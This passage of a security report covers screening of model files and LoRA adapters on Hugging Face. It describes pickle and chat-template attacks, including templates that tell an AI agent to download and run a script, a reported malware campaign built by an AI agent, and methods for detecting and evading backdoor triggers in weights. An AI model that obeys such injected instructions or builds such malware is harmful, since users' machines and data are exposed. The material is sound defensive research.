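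Even the loss from sound adapters was largely avoidable. In an earlier run, adding each of the four at half weight instead of in full brought the score to 70.5%, about the same as the unmerged model, although the score on programming problems still fell from 62.8% to 56.1%. Aharon and colleagues suspect that faulty adapters also caused some of the severe losses in earlier research on merging. That is plausible, but they tested their own selection of adapters, not the ones used in those studies.

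To find out how common the faults were, researchers took a random sample of 80 adapters from Hugging Face search results, 40 for Llama 3.1 and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3. Only 6 of the 80 passed. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 changed the weights too little. No Mistral adapter passed, mostly because their makers had trained them for v0.1 or v0.2. In further samples for three other models, between 7.5% and 12.5% passed.

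These figures do not mean that more than nine in ten public adapters are defective, because an adapter for Mistral version 0.2 may work well with that version and count as a failure only for someone who found it in a search and assumed it fitted version 0.3. The size limit is also open to question. Aharon and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to it, but one of their four sound adapters had a size of 1.07 and would have failed at a limit of 1.5, so some of the 11 "near-zero" adapters may be weak rather than empty.

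All of these faults look like mistakes, and the paper does not present any of them as an attack. The settings file of the most damaging adapter even listed the correct base. A screener looking only for signs of malice would have accepted that adapter, and the merged model would have lost 23 points on the mathematics test.

The base check compares two names, so it works only if the contributor recorded the right one. Aharon and colleagues also calculated hashes of the base model's files so that others merging the adapters can confirm they have the same base. They then ran the model with and without each adapter on ten short prompts. This confirmed that the near-empty adapter had no effect but did not reveal the adapter for the wrong base, which changed the model's choice of next word by an amount within the range of the sound adapters. Llama 3 and 3.1 are so similar that the mismatched adapter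 still produced coherent text, and the damage appeared only on the full mathematics test. Aharon and colleagues add that an adapter can pass all their checks and still carry a backdoor.

### Statistical tests of descent

When a complete model has no reliable statement of its base model, a screener can look for evidence in the weights. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so their final weight tables do not match. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If corresponding tables in two models are much more alike than chance would explain, one model probably descends from the other, or both descend from a third.

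The tester needs to know how closely two unrelated models could match by chance. One method uses the fact that many of a neural network's internal units have no natural order. Rearranging them consistently leaves the model's output unchanged but destroys any match with a related model. The tester first calculates how closely the two models match as they are, then repeats the calculation with the units of one model in, say, 999 random orders. If the models are unrelated, the original order is as arbitrary as the others and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match. If the original order clearly matches best, that is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin.

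Such a test can expose a renamed copy of someone else's model, or confirm that a fine-tuned model comes from the base its contributor names. It does not show by itself which of two related models came first. It also cannot be applied directly to an adapter, because an adapter file contains only changes to the base model's weights.

### Who supplies and who receives

DNA providers screen the customers who will receive their products, whereas a model hub checks, at most, who supplied a file, and usually accepts an account as sufficient identification. People who download public models can generally remain anonymous.

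It makes sense to ask about a model's supplier because the people who download a backdoored or infected model are its likely victims. With DNA synthesis, the main worry is instead that the customer will misuse the molecule.

A hub that checks only suppliers cannot identify recipients who intend harm. Someone who removes a model's refusals may publish it from an established account, name the right base model, sign the file and label it accurately. The model would pass every provenance check, and the remaining danger is how people use it after downloading it. Customer screening addresses that danger directly, but it would work less well for weights because the first approved recipient could post a perfect copy elsewhere within minutes.

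Customer screening also has gaps. A scientist with genuine credentials can have bad intentions or pass the material to someone else. An honest customer may unknowingly order a dangerous sequence that another person designed, and the provider would detect this only by screening the sequence.

To try again, a rejected DNA customer needs a new identity that will stand up to checks, while a rejected uploader needs only another account or a new name. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an account that had published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face was back under a different name five hours later. Demanding institutional credentials from uploaders would make it harder to return, but it would also exclude many of the volunteers who make adapters in their spare time. A hub could accept references instead, as HHS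 suggests for DNA customers, but checking them by hand would be a lot of work at the rate new models arrive.

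## Scanning model files for malicious code

A rejected uploader can easily return under another name, so hubs also scan the files, whoever uploaded them. The scanner looks for a harmful program or for instructions that would fetch or start one. The file format largely determines how much it has to look for.

### Why opening a model can run code

A saved model is mostly numbers, but some formats store it as a list of instructions for rebuilding those numbers. The best known is pickle, the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a program opening a pickle file carries out its instructions in order. Some of these import functions from software on the computer, and others run them. Legitimate files use these instructions to reassemble the tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to import a general-purpose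 function and run any code they have written while the file is opening, before anyone uses the model.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face created as a safer alternative, contains no instructions. A header lists the name, size and position of each table, and the rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. As Düzgün points out, the program also rejects any file whose contents do not match the header exactly, so an attacker has no room to add anything else.

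GGUF is the usual format for running language models on personal computers. It combines the weights with the model's settings and a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Loading the weights doesn't run code, but the template is itself a small program, and the software that reads GGUF is less strict than the safetensors loader about unrelated material in the file.

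| Format | Contents | Can loading the weights run code? | What a screener should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding the weights | Yes, unless the loading program restricts them | Every function that the instructions import |
| Safetensors | A header and the weights | No | The files that come with the weights |
| GGUF | Settings, usually a chat template, and the weights | No, but the template runs before every reply | The template, and any material that is not part of the model |

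Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page on the security company JFrog's scanner, warns that models made with the Keras toolkit, like pickle files, can contain code.

Toolkit developers have reduced the danger of pickle but not removed it. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch's default setting since version 2.6 blocks the kind of malicious pickle attackers used on Hugging Face in November 2026. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that lets a pickle import only functions on a safe list. Both protections work only if the person opening the file uses them. Someone who has an old version of PyTorch, or who turned the setting off because an old model would not load, is still exposed.

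### Files that travel with the weights

A model repository also holds files that tell software how to use the weights. The configuration file describes the model's design, such as its number of layers. For an unusual design, the file can point to Python code in the same repository. Hugging Face's loading software runs that code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code". Doing so means running a stranger's code, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

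The consent check has itself had flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three serious ones in Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. They let a malicious repository run code without the user's agreement. Hugging Face had fixed them in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026. Transformers, another Hugging Face library, had a minor flaw. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, it saved a repository's code to the user's computer before asking for consent, but did not run the code if the user refused. Hugging Face fixed this in September 2026.

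Zafran Security, which found the Diffusers flaws, compared them with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That attack exploited how the site processed datasets. Zafran told Mascellino that in both cases, software treated a repository's contents as passive data, though they could run as code. A screener faces the same risk because it opens files from strangers. Careful scanners therefore read a file's instructions without executing them.

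Some repositories include a harmful script and rely on the user to run it. One example is the fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May 2026. Scanning only the weights would have missed its script, which downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers.

Chat templates are harder to judge because a malicious one can do harm without breaking into the computer. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment with no access to the operating system. But templates normally add text to the conversation, so an attacker can use one to add instructions that the user never sees. If the model is running as an agent, which can take actions such as running commands, those instructions can tell it to download and start a program. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the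 attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command.

Researchers knew of this danger before criminals used it on Hugging Face. In July 2025, the company Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates. Düzgün also cites 2026 laboratory work in which Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same problem, because they come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

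### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face starts a new scan whenever a repository changes. Its *Malware Scanning* describes a scan that checks every file with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and can take a few minutes. By late November 2026, according to KIberblick, the site's documentation limited the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes. This would exclude the main file of many language models, unless the uploader splits the weights among several smaller files. Even at four bits each, a common level of compression, nine billion weights take up about 4.5 gigabytes.

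A second scan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, displays the imported functions next to the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and says it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions only on a best-effort basis.

Pickle scanning, like DNA screening, relies on a list of known dangers and can miss one that nobody has listed. But rebuilding tables of weights takes only a few functions, so a tool such as Fickling can instead allow those functions and reject everything else. A DNA provider cannot work from a list of permitted sequences because its customers constantly order new ones.

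The hub also shows results from outside scanners on its file pages:

- Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle, Keras and other formats. In Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, a 2025 update on a partnership that began in October 2024, the company put the number of models it had scanned at 4 million.
- JFrog's scanner analyses what the code in a file does, because, as Hugging Face has observed, code in model files is not always malicious. Its developers designed it to raise fewer false alarms.
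- VirusTotal (2025), a service that gathers the verdicts of many antivirus programs, joined in October 2025. Its results link to a full public report on each file.

In 2025, Cisco, whose security division develops ClamAV, also began scanning every public file uploaded to the hub. It updated ClamAV to detect risky code in common model formats, which the program had not covered before.

Several scanners are better than one, but they can all miss the same file. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved the scanner. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar miss after Hugging Face had added the outside scanners. The repository contained no real weights, only a tiny pickle file that gave an attacker remote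 access to the user's computer. When researchers found it on 30 March 2026, it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site either had reported no issue or still had the file in its queue, and people could download it before all the checks had finished.

### Whether a warning blocks a download

When a scanner classifies a file on Hugging Face as unsafe, the site shows visitors a message and advises the repository's owner to remove the file, but the flag alone does not block downloads. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, a thread on the company's forum, a user asked whether someone could lose their account over a flagged file. The reply described the flag as just a warning to users and the owner.

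*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a May 2026 case involving a repository presented as a set of LoRA weights. In a controlled test, opening its files ran commands, collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it.

A warning on a web page also reaches only people who visit the page. In an older test by Protect AI, a program that fetched a flagged model directly from the hub received no warning and loaded the model, including its code. Companies often fetch models this way, so those that want to block flagged files have to do it themselves, for example by letting their programs load models only from an internal store of approved copies.

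Hugging Face scans a file and decides separately whether to remove it. Until it decides, the person downloading the file bears the risk. A DNA provider, by contrast, holds a flagged order until a reviewer has decided what to do.

### The scan of 26 November 2026

For the security project Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models. This is the broadest published search of the site. By the following day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

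According to Faisal, the repositories with GGUF files held 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan also covered 572,184 chat templates, and that Düzgün's software analysed all of them without running any.

Two accounts published the five models. Mir2k published the two that contained the hidden Windows program, and these accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The program did nothing by itself, but an altered template made the model print a command that, if a user ran it, would start the program. Timdedid published three identical models, with 482 downloads. Their templates were written to make an AI agent download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle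 scanners raised no alert on the live files.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report is a count of downloads from Hugging Face, not people, as the report itself explains. Loading one of the Mir2k models was not enough to infect a computer, and copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that helped to start it. As KIberblick notes, nobody knows how many computers were infected.

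Download counts can mislead for other reasons too. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and that someone may have inflated the figures to make the repository look trustworthy. According to Faisal, the count for the five GGUF models kept rising after Düzgün's report and reached 2,807 on 28 November. Some of the later downloads may have come from people investigating the files.

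The count of five malicious repositories depends on what one researcher's tool, gguf-radar, recognises and on that researcher's judgement of the results. The tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden material in GGUF files, and it found such signs in five public models on one day. This is not an estimate of all the malicious repositories on the hub. It excludes other kinds of problem, such as malicious Python scripts, and anything Hugging Face had already removed.

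KIberblick independently checked parts of the story. One model's copy was still on Ollama, and its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report, so KIberblick could confirm that the files were identical without downloading the model. The model's page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick did not test gguf-radar, which had been public for only two days, and advised readers to inspect its code before running it in isolation.

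### Repositories built by an AI agent

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog published a report on a malicious campaign, which ThreatRoundup summarises. JFrog believes with high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the campaign. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a fake Llama model whose files were designed to steal passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded them. The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the model on its own machine, and the malicious code published the agent's keys and a database password on Hugging Face. The leak also included the agent's task list, which led JFrog to conclude that an agent had made the repositories. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

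The first model had three ways to run malicious code: Python code that the configuration file pointed to, pickle files and a chat template. Up-to-date loading software would have blocked the pickles and the template, although some servers that run models do not restrict templates in the same way. The Python code would have run for anyone who had turned on the "trust remote code" setting. The account then returned under a new name and published a second model, which contained no weights. The site displayed no warning about this second model.

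Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were disguised as usable models. Nine were malformed and used by the agent for testing, and the remaining two appear from their names to have been stores for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the code had collected anything from a real victim.

The quick removal is encouraging, but it followed an unusually careless leak. The case also shows how easily an attacker can now try variations, since the agent produced 13 repositories in a day and could see which ones drew a warning. If many attackers work this way, a hub that relies on recognising earlier attacks will have to update its scanners much more often.

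### Safer formats and repeated scans

The most effective precaution is to choose a file format that cannot run code, because this removes a whole type of attack without relying on a scanner to detect it. A hub or project that accepts contributions can ask for safetensors and refuse pickle, though contributors with older models then have to convert their files. Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor needs no code.

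A screener also has to examine the whole repository, including configuration files, scripts and templates. The screener can take only the weights from a contributor and get the rest from a trusted source. ThreatRoundup recommends replacing the file's chat template with one the team has reviewed. For GGUF files, Düzgün's cleaning tool removes unrelated material so that a recipient can keep a useful model. If a repository needs its own Python code, someone should read that code before it runs.

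One scan on arrival is not enough. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates twice on 26 November. A reviewer who checked the templates on 25 November would have approved them. The files already contained the hidden program, but not yet the instructions that made the model promote it. Recipients can deal with such changes by screening each new version and using the approved one until the next has passed.

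A contributor can change the files in a model repository after they have been scanned and approved. This problem rarely arises with DNA orders, because the provider makes the molecule from the sequence it screened, and a customer who wants a different sequence has to place another order.

Scanners change, so old files are worth scanning again even if nobody has altered them. Gguf-radar became public only on 27 November, several days after the first malicious uploads. Hugging Face disabled the repository, but this would not have alerted a company that had already copied one of the models. KIberblick therefore advises organisations to search their servers, temporary storage and internal model collections for the five models, using hashes to find renamed copies.

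## Looking for backdoors in the weight values

File scanners miss backdoors in the weights because these backdoors need no code. A screener can look for them by running the model and studying its answers. Another method, weight-space detection, looks for signs of tampering in the weight values without running the model.

### Why test a model without running it

Running a model reveals a backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger, and guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A small language model may have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), which can form about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Testing the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger, because training the model to respond to it changed some of the weights, and those changes are present whatever the prompt.

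A weight test also spares the screener from running a file that may be dangerous, and it usually takes little computing time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the programme's test teams tried them on models with and without planted backdoors. One detector calculated simple statistics of each model's weights, such as averages and extremes, and passed them to a classifier trained on examples to sort models into clean and backdoored. It checked all the models in one round of the programme in about ten minutes, but took 34 hours in another round, where it calculated far more statistics.

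Researchers often grade such detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The TrojAI detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered tasks from malware detection to language processing, and 0.72 and 0.75 in the other two.

Reese and colleagues found that weight tests worked best on small models and became much less reliable on large ones. They suggest that a large model has many weights its main task hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. As the models grew in the later phases of TrojAI, the more successful detectors were slower ones that ran the model and searched for its trigger.

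### Five statistics from each table of weights

Adapters are convenient for weight tests because they contain only the contributor's changes. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test for adapters that examines attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. Each attention layer has four main tables of weights, called query, key, value and output, and the adapter supplies an update ΔW = BA for each of them.

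The test first splits each update into a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a pattern that may occur in the table's input. The matching u is what the update adds to the output when that pattern occurs, and the singular value σ is the strength of the response. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and at most r of them are above zero, where r is the adapter's rank. An update of rank 16 may change millions of weights, but it has at most 16 nonzero singular values to examine.

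Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. One strong pattern might be enough for such a rule, while a broad skill such as programming would need several. They therefore expected a poisoned adapter (one trained to contain a backdoor) to have one singular value much larger than the rest.

Two of their five statistics measure this directly. The top share is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread:

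H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)

Here each p is one singular value's share of the total, and ln is the natural logarithm. Low entropy means a few patterns dominate.

In an invented example, one update has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. Both sets add up to 10. The first update's shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its top share is 0.8 and its entropy is 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64. The second update's shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so its top share is 0.4 and its entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three patterns. The researchers expected a backdoor to produce an update like the first.

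| Statistic | What it measures | Update with 8, 1, 1 | Update with 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the strongest pattern | 8 | 4 |
| Overall size | Square root of the sum of the squared singular values | 8.12 | 5.83 |
| Top share | Strongest pattern's share of the total | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | How evenly the patterns share the total | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Kurtosis | Whether a few individual weights changed far more than the rest | Needs the full update | Needs the full update |

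Five statistics for each of four tables give 20 numbers, and these are all the detector knows about an adapter. It first puts them on a common scale by subtracting the average for the training adapters and dividing by the standard deviation. It then combines them by logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two groups:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

The x values are the 20 scaled numbers. Training on labelled adapters sets the constant b and the w values, which determine how much each number affects the score. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the detector flags any adapter whose score reaches a threshold.

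### What the February 2026 test showed

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to train the detector and set its threshold. The benign adapters were trained on eight public datasets covering subjects including general instructions, mathematics and programming.

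The trigger was the rare token "cf" in half of the poisoned adapters and the phrase "Important update:" in the other half. Between 1% and 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. The researchers set aside a fifth of the calibration adapters to choose the threshold, which was near 0.4 for each base model. They then tested the detector on 50 new benign adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and it made no errors for any of the three base models.

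No single statistic would have done this well. The best one for Llama was kurtosis, with an average AUC of 0.98 across the four tables, but the best for Qwen and Gemma were top share and entropy, each at about 0.83. The largest singular value and the overall size were the weakest for all three. The direction of a difference could also change between base models, so a screener cannot treat every adapter with a high top share as suspicious.

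The differences between base models were larger than those between benign and poisoned adapters, so each base model needs its own detector. Anyone who wants to screen adapters for a new base model first has to make or collect several hundred labelled ones. A hub could do this for a few popular base models, but it could hardly do it for every model that someone has fine-tuned.

The test conditions were also favourable. The poisoned adapters in the test set had the same two triggers as those used for calibration. The same people had made all the adapters in much the same way, but adapters on a hub come from many people who choose different ranks, layers and training methods. The main test used rank-16 adapters applied at the 21st layer of each model. In early layers, benign and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart. Finding no false alarms among 50 benign adapters is compatible with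 a false positive rate of several per cent.

Backdoors may also be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a different weight test had an AUC of 1.00 on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector. They leave attackers who do know about it as an open problem, though they expect that hiding the signs would make the backdoor less effective. The assumption may be reasonable for an attacker who uploads a poisoned adapter today, but it would be less reasonable if a large hub adopted the test and published how it worked.

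### PEFTGuard

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) had already trained a classifier on adapter weights to detect backdoors. They presented this detector, *PEFTGuard*, at a leading security conference in 2025. Its name comes from parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA.

PEFTGuard multiplies out an adapter's updates to the query and value tables in every layer, stacks them, and gives the whole stack to a neural network that learns which patterns indicate a backdoor. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers, whereas the later method uses 20 summary statistics.

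To train and test it, Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored. Their backdoors were more varied than those in the 2026 study. The trigger could be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, or text in the style of the Bible. With Llama-2-7B as the base model, the detector classified between 98% and 100% of adapters correctly for every combination of dataset and trigger type. In one experiment, training on just 100 adapters was enough for 97% accuracy.

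These results came from detectors tested on the same type of trigger they were trained on. Sun and colleagues then trained a detector on each of four trigger types and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was the detector trained on sentence-structure triggers, which correctly classified 95% of the adapters when tested on biblical-style triggers.

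The scores separated backdoored adapters from clean ones better than this accuracy suggests. Even in the worst combination, the AUC was 0.66, so backdoored adapters tended to score higher than clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A screener facing an unknown type of backdoor would have no examples to correct it with. Training on three types, with a different training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, which suggests that the variety of the training set matters more than its size.

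Detection also depended on how the contributor made the adapter. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters worked almost perfectly on three close variants of LoRA. A fourth variant, AdaLoRA, adjusts the rank during training. The detector gave every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter a lower score than every clean one, so a hub using it would have flagged the clean adapters first.

PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier whenever the input dimensions change, as they do between many base models. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade it, but doing so often weakened the backdoor or damaged the adapter's normal performance.

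### Reading the trigger from the weights

A score gives the screener little to act on. If the test could identify the trigger, the screener could type it in and see what the model does. In November 2026, Khilar showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the trigger can sometimes be identified without running the suspect model.

Khilar's example is a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities. When someone asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model correctly answers Lima. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the wrong suggestion. The test takes the model's weights, with no information about the phrase or whether one exists, and ranks "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

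It is based on the idea that a model trained to watch for a word must have changed the weights that first process that word. The screener needs the suspect model, its trusted base model and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral sentence openings, and record what reaches each of the early layers. Call this record x. It takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the screener can reuse it for every later suspect with the same base.
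2. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect to get ΔW, then calculate the size of ΔW·x for each token. A large result means that the fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.
3. Compare the result with those for the clean models, by subtracting their average for the same token and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

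The third step, the comparison, is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens in every model made from the same base, whatever the training data. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean models without this step, the rankings correlated at 0.78. Khilar ran the test with and without the comparison in three cases, and the test found the trigger in all three, but only when the comparison was included.

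Khilar fixed the procedure before making the trigger phrases for the main test. The models also learned decoys, similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that did not change their answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could pick a decoy instead of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the procedure's first choice was a token from the real trigger. Eight of these backdoors were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two small models with quite different designs. Recovery failed against an attacker who knew how the procedure worked.

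The 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, so they are a narrower test than 14 models with different triggers would be. All of them performed the same artificial task, and one in eight of their training examples contained the trigger, a much higher share than in the February study. None had more than half a billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B, a common base for public adapters, is more than 20 times as large as SmolLM2-360M. The test would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because it discards such tokens.

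When the test does work, though, it recovers a token that the screener can delete from prompts to weaken the backdoor. In an earlier set of six backdoored models, deleting this token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Unlike the learned detectors, the test also works without examples of backdoored models and needs only clean ones.

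In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to read the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model about ten times the size of Khilar's. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music. The researchers then translated the strongest output patterns in the weight changes, the u patterns in the formula for singular values, into lists of words. With their best method, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 experiments.

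This is encouraging because the triggers included conversation topics as well as fixed phrases. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues knew what they had planted and chose in advance which words would count as success. A screener would have to recognise a suspicious word among many lists, and a word like "whale" might come from a legitimate adapter about marine biology.

### Signs of tampering and signs of harm

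A match in DNA screening points to the sequence that could cause the harm, whereas weight tests detect a statistical by-product of the training that inserted the backdoor. A weight test can therefore miss a model that has the harmful behaviour or flag one that doesn't.

Khilar restored every weight that the test had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights had therefore revealed the trigger but were not needed to make the model respond to it. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the test still ranked its trigger first. Khilar also tried a version of the test that only detects whether a model has a backdoor. It flagged two of six clean models trained in smaller steps than usual. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

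Petrowitsch and colleagues used control models to look for the same problem. For each backdoored model, they trained a harmless one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their own trigger-finding test, which runs the model but only on one token at a time, ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless model as in the backdoored one. Without the control, the high rank would have looked like a successful detection. The test had found a phrase that both models learned to recognize, although only the backdoored model misbehaved when it appeared.

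*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) supports the same conclusion for adapters with damaged safety training, using statistics much like those in the February test. Paul trained some adapters to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier separated both kinds from normal adapters, and from each other, without error, although the test sets were very small. On a standard set of harmful requests, models complied 27% of the time with the first kind of adapter, 15% with the second, and 11% with normal adapters. The classifier had identified both kinds equally clearly, so a flag showed that the training had been unusual, but a screener would have had to run the model to learn whether it had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

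The scores were still informative among adapters trained in similar ways. Across 24 of them, Paul found a correlation of 0.72 between an adapter's score and how often the model complied with harmful requests. The relationship did not hold for adapters made by a different method. These adapters left the model unable to write coherent text, yet the classifier rated all of them healthier than any adapter with reversed preferences.

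A learned weight detector depends on its training examples much as DNA screening depends on its list of known sequences. But a new danger can be added to the DNA list as a single entry, which every screener can then check for. Extending a weight detector to a new kind of backdoor requires making many adapters that contain it for each base model, then retraining the detector.

The statistical signs of a backdoor may also be easier to remove than the backdoor itself, which can survive changes to the weights that erase them. By contrast, someone who alters a dangerous DNA sequence to avoid a match risks destroying what makes it dangerous, although AI design tools have reduced that risk. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared detection methods based on weights, internal activity and outputs, and found that none withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor.

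Reese and colleagues suggest using weight tests to decide which models should get a slower search for a trigger. This would suit a busy hub. The slower search could find an input that makes the model misbehave, which is evidence that a weight score doesn't provide. But a backdoored model that the weight test misses would never reach the second test, so the hub would also need to test some of the models that passed by running them.

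## Testing how a contributed model behaves

Testers can detect removed safeguards just by sending the contributed model harmful requests, because a model without safeguards will answer them no matter who sends them. Ordinary tests rarely detect a backdoor because they do not contain the input that triggers it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same data minus the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Lelle trained adapters to sort messages into attacks on a chatbot and harmless requests. A clean adapter classified 95.7% of the 116 test messages correctly, and one whose backdoor worked every time classified 94.8% correctly, a difference of one message.

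Scores changed noticeably on one of the four standard tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They shifted by up to 10%, falling in models trained to stop refusing requests and rising in models trained to be negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a screener could treat an unusual score as a sign of tampering. However, they could recognise the shift only because they had a clean model trained on the same data, which the recipient of a stranger's model does not have.

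Trying many prompts does not solve the problem either. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which contestants had to find backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon lists automated prompting among the approaches that did not quite work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to narrow the search.

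### Microsoft's scanner

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, uses this to get the trigger from the model itself. It works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message, which often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token, so that the texts vary.
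2. **Find recurring fragments.** After removing duplicates, the scanner groups similar texts and takes the largest group. It keeps runs of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of these texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
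4. **Test the best candidates.** It adds each of the ten to a larger set of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

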